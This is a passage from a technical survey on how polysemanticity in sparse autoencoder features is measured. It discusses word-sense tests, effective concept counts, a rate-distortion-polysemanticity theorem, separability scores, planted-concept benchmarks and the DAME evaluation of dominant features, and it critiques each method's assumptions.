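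Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the feature encodes lexical form, and reject reading the list of words as evidence of hundreds of concepts. But a feature for the form of "foot" should be inactive on "church", since the two words share neither their letters nor their token. At most, feature 5132 could be a union of 232 word forms, and the count doesn't establish even that. With ten sentences per sense, a feature that fired at random on 47.5% of sentences, regardless of the word and its sense, would be sense-blind for roughly 215 to 280 of the 407 words, depending on how often it has to fire on each sense. The observed 232 is within that range, so it reflects how often the feature fires and is little evidence of why it fires.

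A single broad property is at least as plausible an explanation. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph. Others fire mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which the team calls meaningful words. Whether a token belonged to this group predicted whether such a feature fired with an AUC of about 0.8. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) also reports features that fire on all tokens of a part of speech. An explainer that saw only examples of such a feature could list many topics, although the feature carries one grammatical concept.

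However, "meaningful words" can't fully explain feature 5132. All the test words are nouns or verbs, yet the feature is inactive on about half of the inputs. Something else about the sentence, such as the word's position, would have to explain why the feature is active on some inputs and not others. The Gemma features of this kind were also mostly in early layers, whereas feature 5132 is in the ninth of its model's twelve layers.

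Sun and colleagues describe another kind of feature, whose concepts are harder to count. In Gemma's middle layers, some pairs of features with opposite directions fire on long stretches of text and seem to represent whatever that text is about. One pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the team steered the model with such pairs, a judge could usually match the continuation to one of the two features if it saw examples from the same passage. Its verdict was "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases with those examples, and in 53% to 80% with examples from other passages. Such a feature could represent a different topic in every passage but always have the same function of marking the current topic.

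Feature 5132 may also respond to many concepts. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the frequently active features, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. It would be useful to measure how often feature 5132 fires on each word. If it responds to word forms, it should fire on nearly all sentences with "foot" and almost none with some other word. If it responds to a property of the context, it should fire on roughly half of the sentences for every word. Testing words such as "the" and "of" would show whether it responds only to meaningful words.

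Feature 5132 also has an automatic label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Ait Hou and Hwa treat the feature's frequent activity as proof that this label is wrong. The label is certainly incomplete, since the test words include no adjectives or adverbs, but it could still describe the feature's strongest activations, because the sense-blind test compares the two senses of a word with each other and not with the feature's maximum.

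### Varied contexts can share a word

Any method that infers several concepts from varied contexts can make the mistake that Ait Hou and Hwa describe. PRISM, for example, would put contexts about loans and contexts about rivers in separate clusters even if the feature responded only to the token "bank", just as it can split a spelling pattern across several subjects. Levinson's feature for "too hot" and "me too" may also respond to the word "too" rather than to two senses of it.

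Ait Hou and Hwa recommend checking whether a feature's strongest examples share a word, and testing whether it separates the senses if they do. That test would not be enough by itself, because a union of both senses also fires on both. Sentences that keep the meaning and change the word can tell the two apart:

| Test sentence | Feature for the word "bank" | Union of lenders and riversides | Feature for common nouns |
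|---|---|---|---|
| "The loan came from a bank." | Active | Active | Active |
| "The boat drifted to the bank." | Active | Active | Active |
| "The loan came from a lender." | Inactive | Active | Active |
| "The boat drifted to the shore." | Inactive | Active | Active |
| "The lamp fell off a table." | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The table gives the response on the last word of each sentence, so that a left-to-right model has already read the context. If the first column matches the feature's behavior, the explanation needs only one component, "the word 'bank' in any sense". A method that counts concepts should then record one, unless it counts only meanings as concepts. If the last column matches, no list of topics would complete the explanation, because the next noun could come from any subject.

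## Measures that start from known concepts

Besides word senses, researchers can list other kinds of concepts in advance. With any such list, they can measure how a feature's activation or direction divides among the concepts. The list can come from people who label real text, for example by news topic. Researchers can also build artificial activations from concepts they choose themselves, called planted concepts. They then know each concept's direction and when it is present.

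### An effective number of concepts

The simplest measure uses only the share of a feature's activation that goes to each concept. For the three-topic feature, the shares are 0.6 for time, 0.3 for encryption and 0.1 for weddings. A plain count gives three concepts, but it gives weddings as much weight as time. The effective number of concepts takes the shares $s_c$ into account:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c s_c^2} = \frac{1}{0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01} = 2.17$$

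The sum, 0.46, is the chance that two randomly chosen activating passages are about the same topic. With $N$ equally common topics, that chance would be $1/N$, so the feature is as varied as one with 2.17 equally common topics. Ecologists use this standard measure for species diversity, and it is only an illustration here.

The effective number depends on the list of concepts. If weddings and units of time count as one concept, perhaps because both involve dates, the number falls to 1.72, although the feature has not changed. A finer list raises the number, which is the granularity problem again.

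| Concepts on the list | Shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Time, encryption, weddings | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.17 |
| Time or weddings, encryption | 0.7, 0.3 | 1.72 |
| Clock time, calendar, encryption, weddings | 0.35, 0.25, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.51 |

The effective number also depends on the text and on how one computes the shares. A collection with equally many passages on each topic would give 3. If the shares were of total activation instead of passages, and passages about weddings activated the feature three times as strongly as the others, the shares would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the effective number would be 2.67.

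Other measures of spread use entropy, which gives rare topics more weight. The entropy of the original shares is 1.30 bits, equivalent to $2^{1.30} = 2.45$ equally common topics. *TopK Language Models* (2025) uses entropy to measure how widely a neuron's activations spread over groups of tokens with related meanings, and *CoE* (2025) uses a normalised entropy for units in image models.

### How far a direction is from a single concept

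If the concepts are planted, one can also compare them with a feature's direction. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* assumes that each activation vector is the sum of the directions $v_\ell$ of the concepts present. For an SAE with $m$ features, whose directions are $w_i$, it defines polysemanticity as

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_{\ell}\,\cos^2(w_i, v_\ell)\right)$$

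The formula measures how far each feature's direction is from that of the closest concept. $P$ is zero only when every feature aligns exactly with one concept or its opposite. A feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of 0.5 with each, so it contributes 0.5 to the average.

$P$ depends only on each feature's closest concept, so it doesn't count concepts. Suppose the squared cosines of the three-topic feature with its topics were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It would contribute 0.4, the same as a feature split 0.6 to 0.4 between two concepts, although their effective numbers would be 2.17 and 1.92. An SAE could also reach $P = 0$ if all its features represented the same concept, which is why the paper considers polysemanticity together with two other quantities.

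The rate $R$ is the average number of active features per input, and the distortion $D$ is the average squared reconstruction error. Both terms come from information theory, where the rate is the cost of sending a message and the distortion is the error in what arrives. The paper then asks for the lowest rate that an SAE can have while keeping distortion below $D_0$ and polysemanticity below $P_0$:

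$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \min\{R : D \le D_0,\; P \le P_0\}$$

### A toy SAE with too few features

In the paper's toy example, an SAE with three features has to represent four concepts, each present with probability 0.2, and at most two features can be active at once. The features start out almost monosemantic. During training, their directions rotate until they mix concepts, and the distortion falls below the lowest a monosemantic SAE could reach at the same rate.

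The caption describes the four concepts as orthogonal vectors in two dimensions, but a plane can contain only two mutually orthogonal directions. The arithmetic is simpler in four dimensions, with concepts that occur independently. A monosemantic SAE can then cover three concepts and has to ignore the fourth, which adds 0.2 to the distortion. An SAE that instead merges the third and fourth concepts into one feature loses half the squared length of either concept when it occurs without the other, as in the earlier merging example. This happens on 32% of inputs, so the merged feature adds only 0.16. The limit of two active features adds another 0.008 in either case.

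| SAE | Polysemanticity | Rate | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, each for one concept | 0 | 0.592 | 0.208 |
| Two features for one concept each, one merged | 0.167 | 0.746 | 0.168 |
| Four features, each for one concept | 0 | 0.771 | 0.029 |

The merged feature saves 0.04, the probability that both of its concepts are present. If they never occurred together, merging them would save nothing, as the paper's account of co-occurrence predicts.

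In the last row, a fourth feature removes the mixing and most of the distortion at almost the same rate. The paper also concludes that reducing polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires different training data, not a different architecture, but this holds only for SAEs of a fixed size.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem is that $R^*(D_0, P_0)$ never falls when $P_0$ becomes stricter, and the same is true of the lowest distortion at a given rate. This holds without any assumptions about the concepts, because a stricter limit only removes SAEs from the permitted set, and the minimum over a smaller set can't be lower. The same argument works for a limit on any other property, so the theorem provides little information about concepts in particular. It is also consistent with a monosemanticity requirement raising neither the rate nor the distortion, as the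 paper acknowledges.

A second theorem gives the size of the cost, under stronger assumptions. The concepts must be perpendicular, and each feature must read and write a plain sum of concepts, with weights of 0 or 1. For a monosemantic SAE that activates features only for concepts that are present, rate and distortion then add up to a constant:

$$D + R = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of concepts present}]$$

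In the toy calculation this number is 0.8, which matches the first and third rows of the table. Suppose that the best SAE with a rate of at most $k$ is polysemantic. A monosemantic SAE that reconstructs at least as well needs a rate of at least $\mathbb{E}[\text{number of concepts present}] - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest distortion such an SAE can have. The theorem shows that this lower bound exceeds $k$, but it applies only if such a monosemantic SAE exists. With three features for four concepts, none exists, because ignoring one concept alone adds 0.2 to the distortion. A monosemantic SAE then has to accept more distortion or use more features.

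The paper also works out when merging pays for three concepts $i$, $j$ and $k$ and an SAE with two features. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that exactly $i$ and $j$ are present, and so on. If both features can be active, one merged feature for $i$ and $j$ plus one for $k$ beats separate features for $j$ and $k$ when

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

This condition requires $j$ to occur with $i$ more often than without it, which is different from requiring the two to be correlated. Two independent concepts that are each present 60% of the time satisfy it, because the probability that both occur is 0.36 and the probability that $j$ occurs without $i$ is 0.24. Two rare concepts can be strongly correlated and still fail it if each usually occurs without the other.

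The answer depends on the assumption about weights. For independent concepts that each have a probability of 0.2, the condition fails because 0.04 is less than 0.16. But merging such concepts lowered the distortion in the calculation above, because the merged feature could activate at partial strength when only one concept was present. Real SAEs also have graded activations, so they may merge concepts more readily than the formula predicts.

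The paper's simulations used 20 concepts in six dimensions, so the concepts could not all be perpendicular. The simulations varied both the number of active features and a penalty on polysemanticity. Lowering any one of the three quantities still made it harder to lower the other two.

### Checking existing scores against the tradeoff

The concept directions in a real language model are unknown, so nobody can compute $P$. The paper instead tests whether nine existing scores from SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs, behave as a measure of polysemanticity should. It compares pairs of Gemma SAEs in which one SAE's rate and distortion are both lower than or equal to the other's. That SAE is expected to be the more polysemantic. A score's violation rate is the share of pairs in which it ranks the other SAE as more polysemantic, and a random score would have a violation rate of 0.5.

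| Score | Violation rate, top-k SAEs | Violation rate, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.886 | 0.993 |
| Absorption | 0.480 | 0.766 |
| Splitting | 0.441 | 0.411 |
| Sparse probing | 0.351 | 0.709 |

ReLU SAEs are the original type, with a sparsity penalty. Sparse probing tests how well a few features predict human labels. The paper concludes that none of the nine scores clearly follows the tradeoff, and that automated interpretability, the most expensive, does worst.

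The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares the best possible SAEs under each pair of limits, and trained SAEs may not be the best possible. A badly trained SAE can have higher rate, distortion and polysemanticity than a good one, and even an exact measure of polysemanticity would then count as a violation. The 0.993 for automated interpretability may only mean that better SAEs are better in several ways at once.

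Planted concepts allow a more direct test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known concepts and checked whether those that recovered the concepts better got higher SAEBench scores. One score, which measures how well removing features rids a classifier of a spurious association, became negatively correlated with actual recovery when the test removed many features. On Gemma, that score and another based on removing features could fall as training progressed. The most reliable score was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, so both audits offer some support for probing.

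This test doesn't work for automated interpretability, because planted concepts have no accompanying text for an explainer to interpret. Automated interpretability scores are at least repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.004 around an average of 0.839 in five runs on one Gemma SAE. But as Chanin points out, a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing.

### How well activations separate labelled concepts

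With labels on real text, researchers can compare SAE features with a model's own neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used five such datasets. Two have labels for words (parts of speech and types of name) and three have labels for whole texts (news topics, emotions and the 14 categories of the encyclopaedia dataset DBpedia). The models were Gemma 2 2B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

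They first took the 80 neurons or features with the highest average activation for each concept and measured how many the concepts shared. For parts of speech, the overlap fell from about 38% for neurons to about 18% for an SAE with 16,000 features. But this comparison ignores how strongly a feature responds to each concept. A feature might activate strongly on nouns and much less on verbs, and still be among the top 80 for both.

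The separability score therefore compares full distributions. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a feature's activation on inputs with concept $i$, let $M$ be the average of the $k$ distributions, and let $H$ be entropy in bits. The score is

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The numerator, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is how much information the activation gives about which concept is present, if all concepts are equally common. Because of the square root, a score of 0.7 for one feature corresponds to about half of the possible information. The table shows averages over neurons or features. The SAE rows give the number of features, followed by the average number active.

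| Gemma 2 2B | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000, 285 active | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| SAE, 16,000, 116 active | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000, 197 active | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| SAE, 65,000, 93 active | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

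SAE features score higher than neurons on every dataset, and the same pattern holds for the DeepSeek model. At either size, the sparser SAE, which has fewer active features, scores higher on all five datasets. Size has a less consistent effect. The larger SAE with 197 active features scores higher than the smaller one with 116 on only two of the five.

A feature can separate concepts and still respond to several of them. If the three-topic feature is tested on time, encryption and weddings and fires equally strongly on all three, it scores 0. If it fires strongly on time, moderately on encryption and weakly on weddings, with no overlap between the activations for each, it scores 1, the same as a feature that fires on encryption alone. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that a feature with clearly distinct distributions may still be considered monosemantic, but an explanation of when it fires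 would need to include all three concepts.

The higher scores for sparse SAEs may also come partly from a special rule that gives a feature a score of 1 if all its activations belong to one concept. With four equally common news topics, a feature that fires on just two random stories has a 25% chance of meeting this condition, and one that fires on a single story always meets it. Features that fire this rarely are more likely in large, sparse SAEs. The definition also doesn't specify whether the distributions include inactive inputs. If they did, and the special rule did not apply, a feature that fired on 1% of sports stories and nothing else would score only about 0.05. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would show how much of the increase comes from rare activations.

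The score predicts how selectively some methods erase a concept. The same study tested methods for erasing one concept from a model while leaving the others intact, and measured selectivity as how much more accuracy fell on the target concept than on the rest. For partial methods, which reduce an activation according to how closely it is tied to the target, selectivity had a correlation of 0.77 with separability. The data combine neurons with SAE features, so some of this correlation may reflect the overall difference between the two groups.

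Switching features off completely is closer to a test of monosemanticity, since removing a feature that carries only the target concept should not affect other concepts. Here SAEs beat the neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. On parts of speech, removing the features chosen for one category from any of Gemma's SAEs reduced accuracy on the other categories by the same amount. Many of the chosen features therefore probably served several categories, although the method may also have removed too many features at once.

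### When nobody has a complete list

A real model doesn't come with a list of its concepts. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, name the need for external labels as the main limitation of the separability score and a related measure. An incomplete list can make a perfectly monosemantic feature score badly. If a feature's only concept is missing from the list and perpendicular to everything on it, the feature contributes 1 to $P$, the worst possible value. If all news topics contained similar quotations, a feature for quotation marks would have a separability near 0 on those topics.

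The opposite error is also possible, because a feature may respond to concepts that the dataset doesn't contain. A feature that fires on sport and no other news topic would score 1, even if it also fired on recipes and computer code. Another problem is that a text may have only one label when two are correct. For example, a news story about Microsoft and Dell winning an Air Force contract is labelled business. Fereidouni and colleagues found that three units' responses to it lay between business and technology, and took this as a sign of polysemanticity, but the story is about both topics.

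Filus and Pokuciński's alternative does without labels. For each feature, it takes pairs of inputs that activate the feature and measures how many other features they have in common:

$$s = \text{average of } \frac{|B_1 \cap B_2|}{|B_1 \cup B_2|}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the sets of features active on the two inputs. In experiments with image models, a feature that fired on a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food scored only 0.05. The score uses the SAE's own features instead of a list of known concepts, so faults in those features affect the score. On text, a feature for the word "bank" would probably also score low despite carrying only one concept, because passages about loans and rivers share few other features.

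A list can still be useful if it is complete within a narrow area. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* uses the 26 possible first letters of a token and tests SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on nearly 169,000 tokens. For each letter, it picks the feature whose encoder best matches the letter and counts how many letters this feature covers, meaning that it fires on at least half of their tokens. The table shows averages for top-k SAEs with 65,000 features:

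| Active features per token | Letters covered | Precision for the intended letter |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.3 | 80% |
| 160 | 1.0 | 42% |
| 640 | 8.9 | 16% |

With 640 active features, "starts with S" is clearly the wrong explanation for a typical feature chosen for S. With 40, precision is much better, but most features fail to activate on over half of the tokens that start with their letter, largely because of absorption. Sparsity therefore makes features purer but less complete, and a score for purity alone would not measure the loss of completeness. A simple classifier could read the first letter from the model's activations with 96% accuracy, so the features' errors are not due to missing letter information in the activations.

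But features with low precision need not be polysemantic. For each letter, the same study looked for the most specific feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Across 36 SAEs, this feature matched the letter closely in only 5% of cases. Many of the other tokens it fired on had the letter in second place, so the feature seemed to stand for something like "the letter near the start". If the only labels are the 26 first letters, that single concept looks like one letter plus errors. Researchers can use labels to refute a particular explanation and to compare SAEs by the same standard, but not to prove whether a feature carries one concept or several.

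Planted concepts can prove this, but only for artificial data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created activations from 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. Some concepts are more specific versions of others, as "golden retriever" is of "dog", and some tend to occur together. They describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. Every concept has its own direction, which is the situation SAEs were designed for, so a type of SAE that fails here is very unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is much weaker evidence that it will work on one, since a real model may not represent concepts this way.

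None of the five SAE types tested recovered the concepts perfectly, but the recommended SAEs have only 4,096 features, too few to represent every concept separately. Matryoshka SAEs, which are also trained to reconstruct the input from smaller subsets of their features, recovered the concepts best despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one after another, reconstructed the input better but did not learn the planted concepts. Because the true concepts are known, this is direct evidence that better reconstruction does not guarantee purer features.

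Researchers could also build a union from the features of a real model. They could take three SAE features with reliable explanations, say for time, encryption and weddings, and define an artificial feature whose activation is the highest of the three. They could then use it to test PRISM, SAGE or any other method that explains features from activating text, since they would know which three concepts the explanation should contain. They could also vary each concept's share of the activations to find out how rare a concept has to be before a method misses it.

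## Scoring a whole dictionary by its most active features

Most scores in the earlier sections describe a single feature. To compare SAEs, researchers usually score a sample of features and take the average. Zhang and Wang (2026) object in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that this average weights a feature that fires on every token the same as one that fires on one token in ten thousand. They name *SAEBench* (2025) among the pipelines that average this way. They propose Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), which scores the most active features separately.

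Zhang and Wang set out five criteria for a good dictionary. Researchers can check three on the dictionary as a whole: it should reconstruct the activations well, contain no unused features and activate only a few features per token. The other two are monosemanticity, which is a property of a single feature, and non-redundancy, which is a property of a pair of features. To score a whole dictionary on these two, researchers have to decide how to combine the results for individual features or pairs.

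### A feature's share of the activation

The dominance of feature $i$ on token $x$ is its share of all the feature activation on that token:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

Its mean dominance $\bar\rho_i$ is the average over tokens. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features. Ten of them are polysemantic, fire on every token and have an interpretability score of 40%. The other 990 score 70%, and 40 of them fire on any given token. The plain average is 69.7%, almost the same as the 70% it would be without the ten polysemantic features. But those ten are 10 of the 50 features active on every token, so if all activations are equally strong, they supply 20% of the activation. Weighting each score by dominance then gives 64%. If the ten fire four times as strongly as the others, they supply half of the activation and the weighted score falls to 55%.

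In real SAEs, which have 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten features that fire most often account for 7.8% of the activation per token in the median SAE. This share is between 3.8% and 12.4% in the middle half of the SAEs and exceeds 30% in a few. At 7.8%, the weighted score in the example would be 67.7%, only two points below the plain average. The aggregation problem is therefore modest in a typical SAE but serious in those with the largest shares.

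The top ten's share tends to rise as SAEs become sparser. In SAEs with the original sparsity penalty, the correlation was between 0.67 and 0.99, depending on the model and dictionary size. For top-k SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, it was close to zero. Zhang and Wang find the rise counterintuitive and suspect that sparsity concentrates the computation in a few features. However, some of the rise is arithmetic, because the same ten features, if they always fire, make up 2.5% of 400 active features but 20% of 50.

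Dominance also measures a feature's activation, not its influence on the output. Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but a feature can activate strongly along a direction that later layers hardly use.

### The DAME procedure

DAME scores an SAE in five steps:

1. Run the SAE on text, typically 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens, and compute every feature's mean dominance. Discard features that fire on fewer than 80 sequences.
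2. Rank the remaining features by mean dominance, divide them into four equal groups and draw 20 features from each.
3. For each feature, give the explainer the 20 sequences with the strongest activations. The explainer sees the most active token in each, but no activation values, and has to write one sentence of at most 15 words.
4. From the remaining sequences, form three sets of 20 with high, middle and low activation.
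5. Give the judge the explanation and one passage from each set, and ask it to rank the three by activation strength. Repeat this for 20 questions.

A feature's score is the share of questions in which the judge gets the whole order right. Guessing would give 1/6, or 16.7%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, is both explainer and judge. Its explanations averaged about 23 words, so they often exceeded the word limit.

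The scores $s_i$ are then averaged within each quarter, which shows whether dominant features do worse than the rest. A single figure for the SAE weights each sampled feature by its dominance:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\bar\rho_i}{\sum_j \bar\rho_j}$$

The sampling works against this goal. If 8,000 features pass the filter, the most dominant quarter contains 2,000, and a random draw of 20 has about a 10% chance of including any of the ten most dominant features. At that size, DAME would usually miss the features that a plain average hides. Scoring all of the top ten or top hundred, plus a sample of the rest, would solve this with little extra work.

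### Socrates and Los Angeles

Zhang and Wang use a hypothetical feature to explain why validation passages need to cover different activation levels. The feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If firings are independent, 100 random passages of 32 tokens have a 73% chance of containing neither. In that case, a judge who always predicts "does not fire" gets a perfect score, whether the explanation names both triggers, only Socrates, or an unrelated topic such as volcanoes.

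This is a good argument against purely random validation passages, but it doesn't apply to the usual detection test, which deliberately includes activating passages. DAME would not score this feature, because it would fire only two or three times in 25,600 tokens and DAME requires 80. Reaching 80 would take about 800,000 tokens.

The table shows how often the judge would put all three passages in the right order if we had that much text. We assume that the two triggers are equally common in the high and middle sets, that the passages in the low set contain neither, and that the judge guesses whenever the explanation doesn't determine the order.

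| High passage | Middle passage | Explanation: "Socrates" | Explanation: "Socrates or Los Angeles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates | Socrates | 50% | 50% |
| Socrates | Los Angeles | 50% | 50% |
| Los Angeles | Socrates | 0% | 50% |
| Los Angeles | Los Angeles | 17% | 50% |
| Average | | 29% | 50% |

DAME penalises the incomplete explanation, but the complete one scores only 50%, because it can't be used to predict which mention activates the feature more. A feature that fires on Socrates alone, with the explanation "Socrates", would also score 50%. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a correctly explained union from a monosemantic feature. Zhang and Wang hope the word limit will prevent explanations from listing unrelated triggers, but "Socrates or Los Angeles" has four words, and "units of time, encryption or weddings" has six.

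### Scores by SAE type and model

The benchmark covers more than 600 SAEs of seven types, including batch top-k, gated and P-anneal SAEs. Batch top-k SAEs limit the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of on each token. Gated SAEs use separate computations for whether a feature fires and how strongly. P-anneal SAEs gradually change the sparsity penalty during training so that it comes closer to counting active features. The accuracy columns compare the most dominant quarter with the average of the other three quarters.

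| SAE type | Median active features | Top ten's share | Dominant quarter | Others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch top-k | 49 | 15.1% | 61.5% | 67.4% | −5.9 |
| Top-k | 100 | 12.0% | 59.2% | 64.3% | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 50 | 17.7% | 61.6% | 65.6% | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | 292 | 15.5% | 67.1% | 70.2% | −3.2 |
| Sparsity penalty | 354 | 10.2% | 60.5% | 61.6% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 682 | 4.5% | 58.7% | 57.6% | +1.1 |
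| Gated | 1,383 | 1.1% | 60.8% | 59.1% | +1.7 |

(The 10.2% leaves out one set of GPT-2 SAEs, for which the share was 4.6%.)

Averaged over SAEs, dominant features score 61.8% and other features 64.1%. The difference is statistically clear but small, and it appears in 65.2% of individual SAEs. The two SAE types that don't show it have so many active features that no feature can dominate much. The typical gated SAE activates more features per token than the model's activations have dimensions, so it is hardly sparse. Zhang and Wang attribute this to training settings they copied from other models.

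The result also varies between models, and between sets of SAEs for the same model:

| Model and source of the SAEs | Dominant quarter | Others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, *SAEBench* | 61.3% | 67.6% | −6.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, CanRager | 63.1% | 67.8% | −4.7 |
| TinyStories, new | 64.9% | 68.0% | −3.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, *SAEBench* | 60.7% | 63.5% | −2.8 |
| GPT-2 Small, JBloom | 66.5% | 67.9% | −1.4 |
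| OPT-125M, new | 44.0% | 43.4% | +0.6 |
| GPT-2 Small, new | 65.3% | 62.6% | +2.7 |

"New" marks SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained; CanRager and JBloom are public collections. The evidence is weaker on larger models. Dominant features scored lower in 75% of the SAEs tested for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 41.7% of those for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and 50% of those for Qwen3-14B. If dominance made no difference, they would score lower in about half. The Qwen results therefore don't support a general rule that dominant features are harder to explain.

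The procedure may make the test harder for features that fire often. Read literally, its high and middle sets are the 20 sequences ranked after the explainer's and the 20 after those. For a feature that fires on 80 sequences, the two sets contain half of them. For one that fires on all 1,600, both sets come from the strongest 4%, where differences in activation may be tiny. To check whether firing frequency explains the gap, Zhang and Wang matched each dominant feature with a less dominant one that fires about equally often. Dominant features still scored 2.1 points lower (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.1), so frequency can't fully explain the gap.

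### Features with nearly the same direction

Redundancy means that one concept takes up several features. Descriptive collision detects this from shared labels, whereas Zhang and Wang call two features redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter have 1.64 times as many redundant partners as active features do on average. Depending on the SAE type, 21% to 40% of the ten most dominant features have a redundant partner in the same quarter, compared with 0.2% to 3.8% of that quarter as a whole.

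A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for a duplicate, because each direction then accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. The features' firing patterns confirm that many of these pairs are not duplicates:

| How the two features fire | Share of redundant pairs |
|---|---|
| On nearly the same tokens | 29.9% |
| One mostly within the other's tokens | 15.3% |
| On largely separate tokens | 21.5% |
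| With partial overlap | 33.3% |

Two features in a Pythia SAE have a cosine similarity of 0.76, but one fires on "they" and the other on "he" and "she". Merging them would lose the distinction between singular and plural.

Zhang and Wang use the term "feature sharding" for features with similar directions that fire in separate contexts. In one Pythia SAE, a feature for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose" have a cosine similarity of 0.74 but fired together on only 7 of 366 tokens. To test whether they have the same effect, the team added each direction to the model's activations after phrases such as "The committee's primary", where neither feature was active. Both additions usually made "aim" more likely as the next word, and by similar amounts in each phrase. The team tested only this word, which they chose after exploring the pair's effects, so the features may affect other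 words differently. But the test shows how counting concepts by the text that activates each feature could assign two concepts to features that share at least one effect.

### Does a low score mean several concepts?

Zhang and Wang conclude that some SAEs look monosemantic under existing scores but are "functionally polysemantic". They are more careful in their appendix, where they say that a high score means an explanation predicts activation better than guessing, but doesn't determine how many concepts the feature carries.

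Their examples support this caution, since some explanations that describe a single topic scored low. One dominant feature scored 0% with an explanation about XML tags and their attributes, and another scored 20% with one about empty data tags in XML. A feature explained as "conjunctions, prepositions, and modal verbs" scored 90%, although those are three kinds of word. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the 0%, since it would get all 20 questions wrong only 2.6% of the time. The explanation may have led the judge to rank weak activations above strong ones.

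A direct comparison suggests that much of the difficulty lies in predicting how strongly a feature fires. On two SAEs chosen because their dominant features did badly, those features scored 11.8 and 9.5 points below the others on DAME, but 0.1 and 0.4 points above them on a test that only measures whether a feature fires. Zhang and Wang conclude that the simpler test misses the problem. But the explanations may cover the activating text equally well for both groups and fail only to describe what makes an activation strong. A controlled experiment shows how much DAME depends on strength. For each of 80 artificial features, the team wrote a correct explanation and one that swapped strong and medium activation, with the same number of concepts in both. DAME scored the correct one higher every time, while tests of whether the feature fires did so for at most 22 features.

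If dominant features carried several topics that a language model could name, longer explanations should help them more than they help other features. On 28 SAEs, Zhang and Wang raised the word limit on explanations from 15 to 30 and then 60. The gap between dominant and other features stayed between 4.1 and 4.8 points. Dominant features could still be unions, because the explainer still received only the 20 strongest sequences, which might all concern one topic. But the result gives no sign that the word limit was keeping explanations from naming several topics.

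A better explainer does not settle the matter either. The team repeated the test on six SAEs with GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model from OpenAI:

| Explainer | Judge | Dominant quarter minus others |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | −11.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mistral-7B | −3.3 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-5.6 Sol | −4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | −18.8 |

The dominant features score lower in every row, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the models. With Mistral as judge, better explanations remove most of the gap, as one would expect if the original explainer had failed to find the right words. But better explanations make the gap much larger when GPT-5.6 Sol is the judge.

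Some features cannot be explained from activating text alone. Sun and colleagues found a pair of features in the last layers of Gemma 2 2B whose combined activation closely tracks the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token. Removing one of the pair changed the entropy far more than removing random features did. The pair has one function, but the passages that activate it need not share a subject or grammar, and the tokens it promotes are mostly meaningless. DAME asks the explainer for patterns in words, syntax or meaning, so an answer such as "the model is uncertain" falls outside what it requests.

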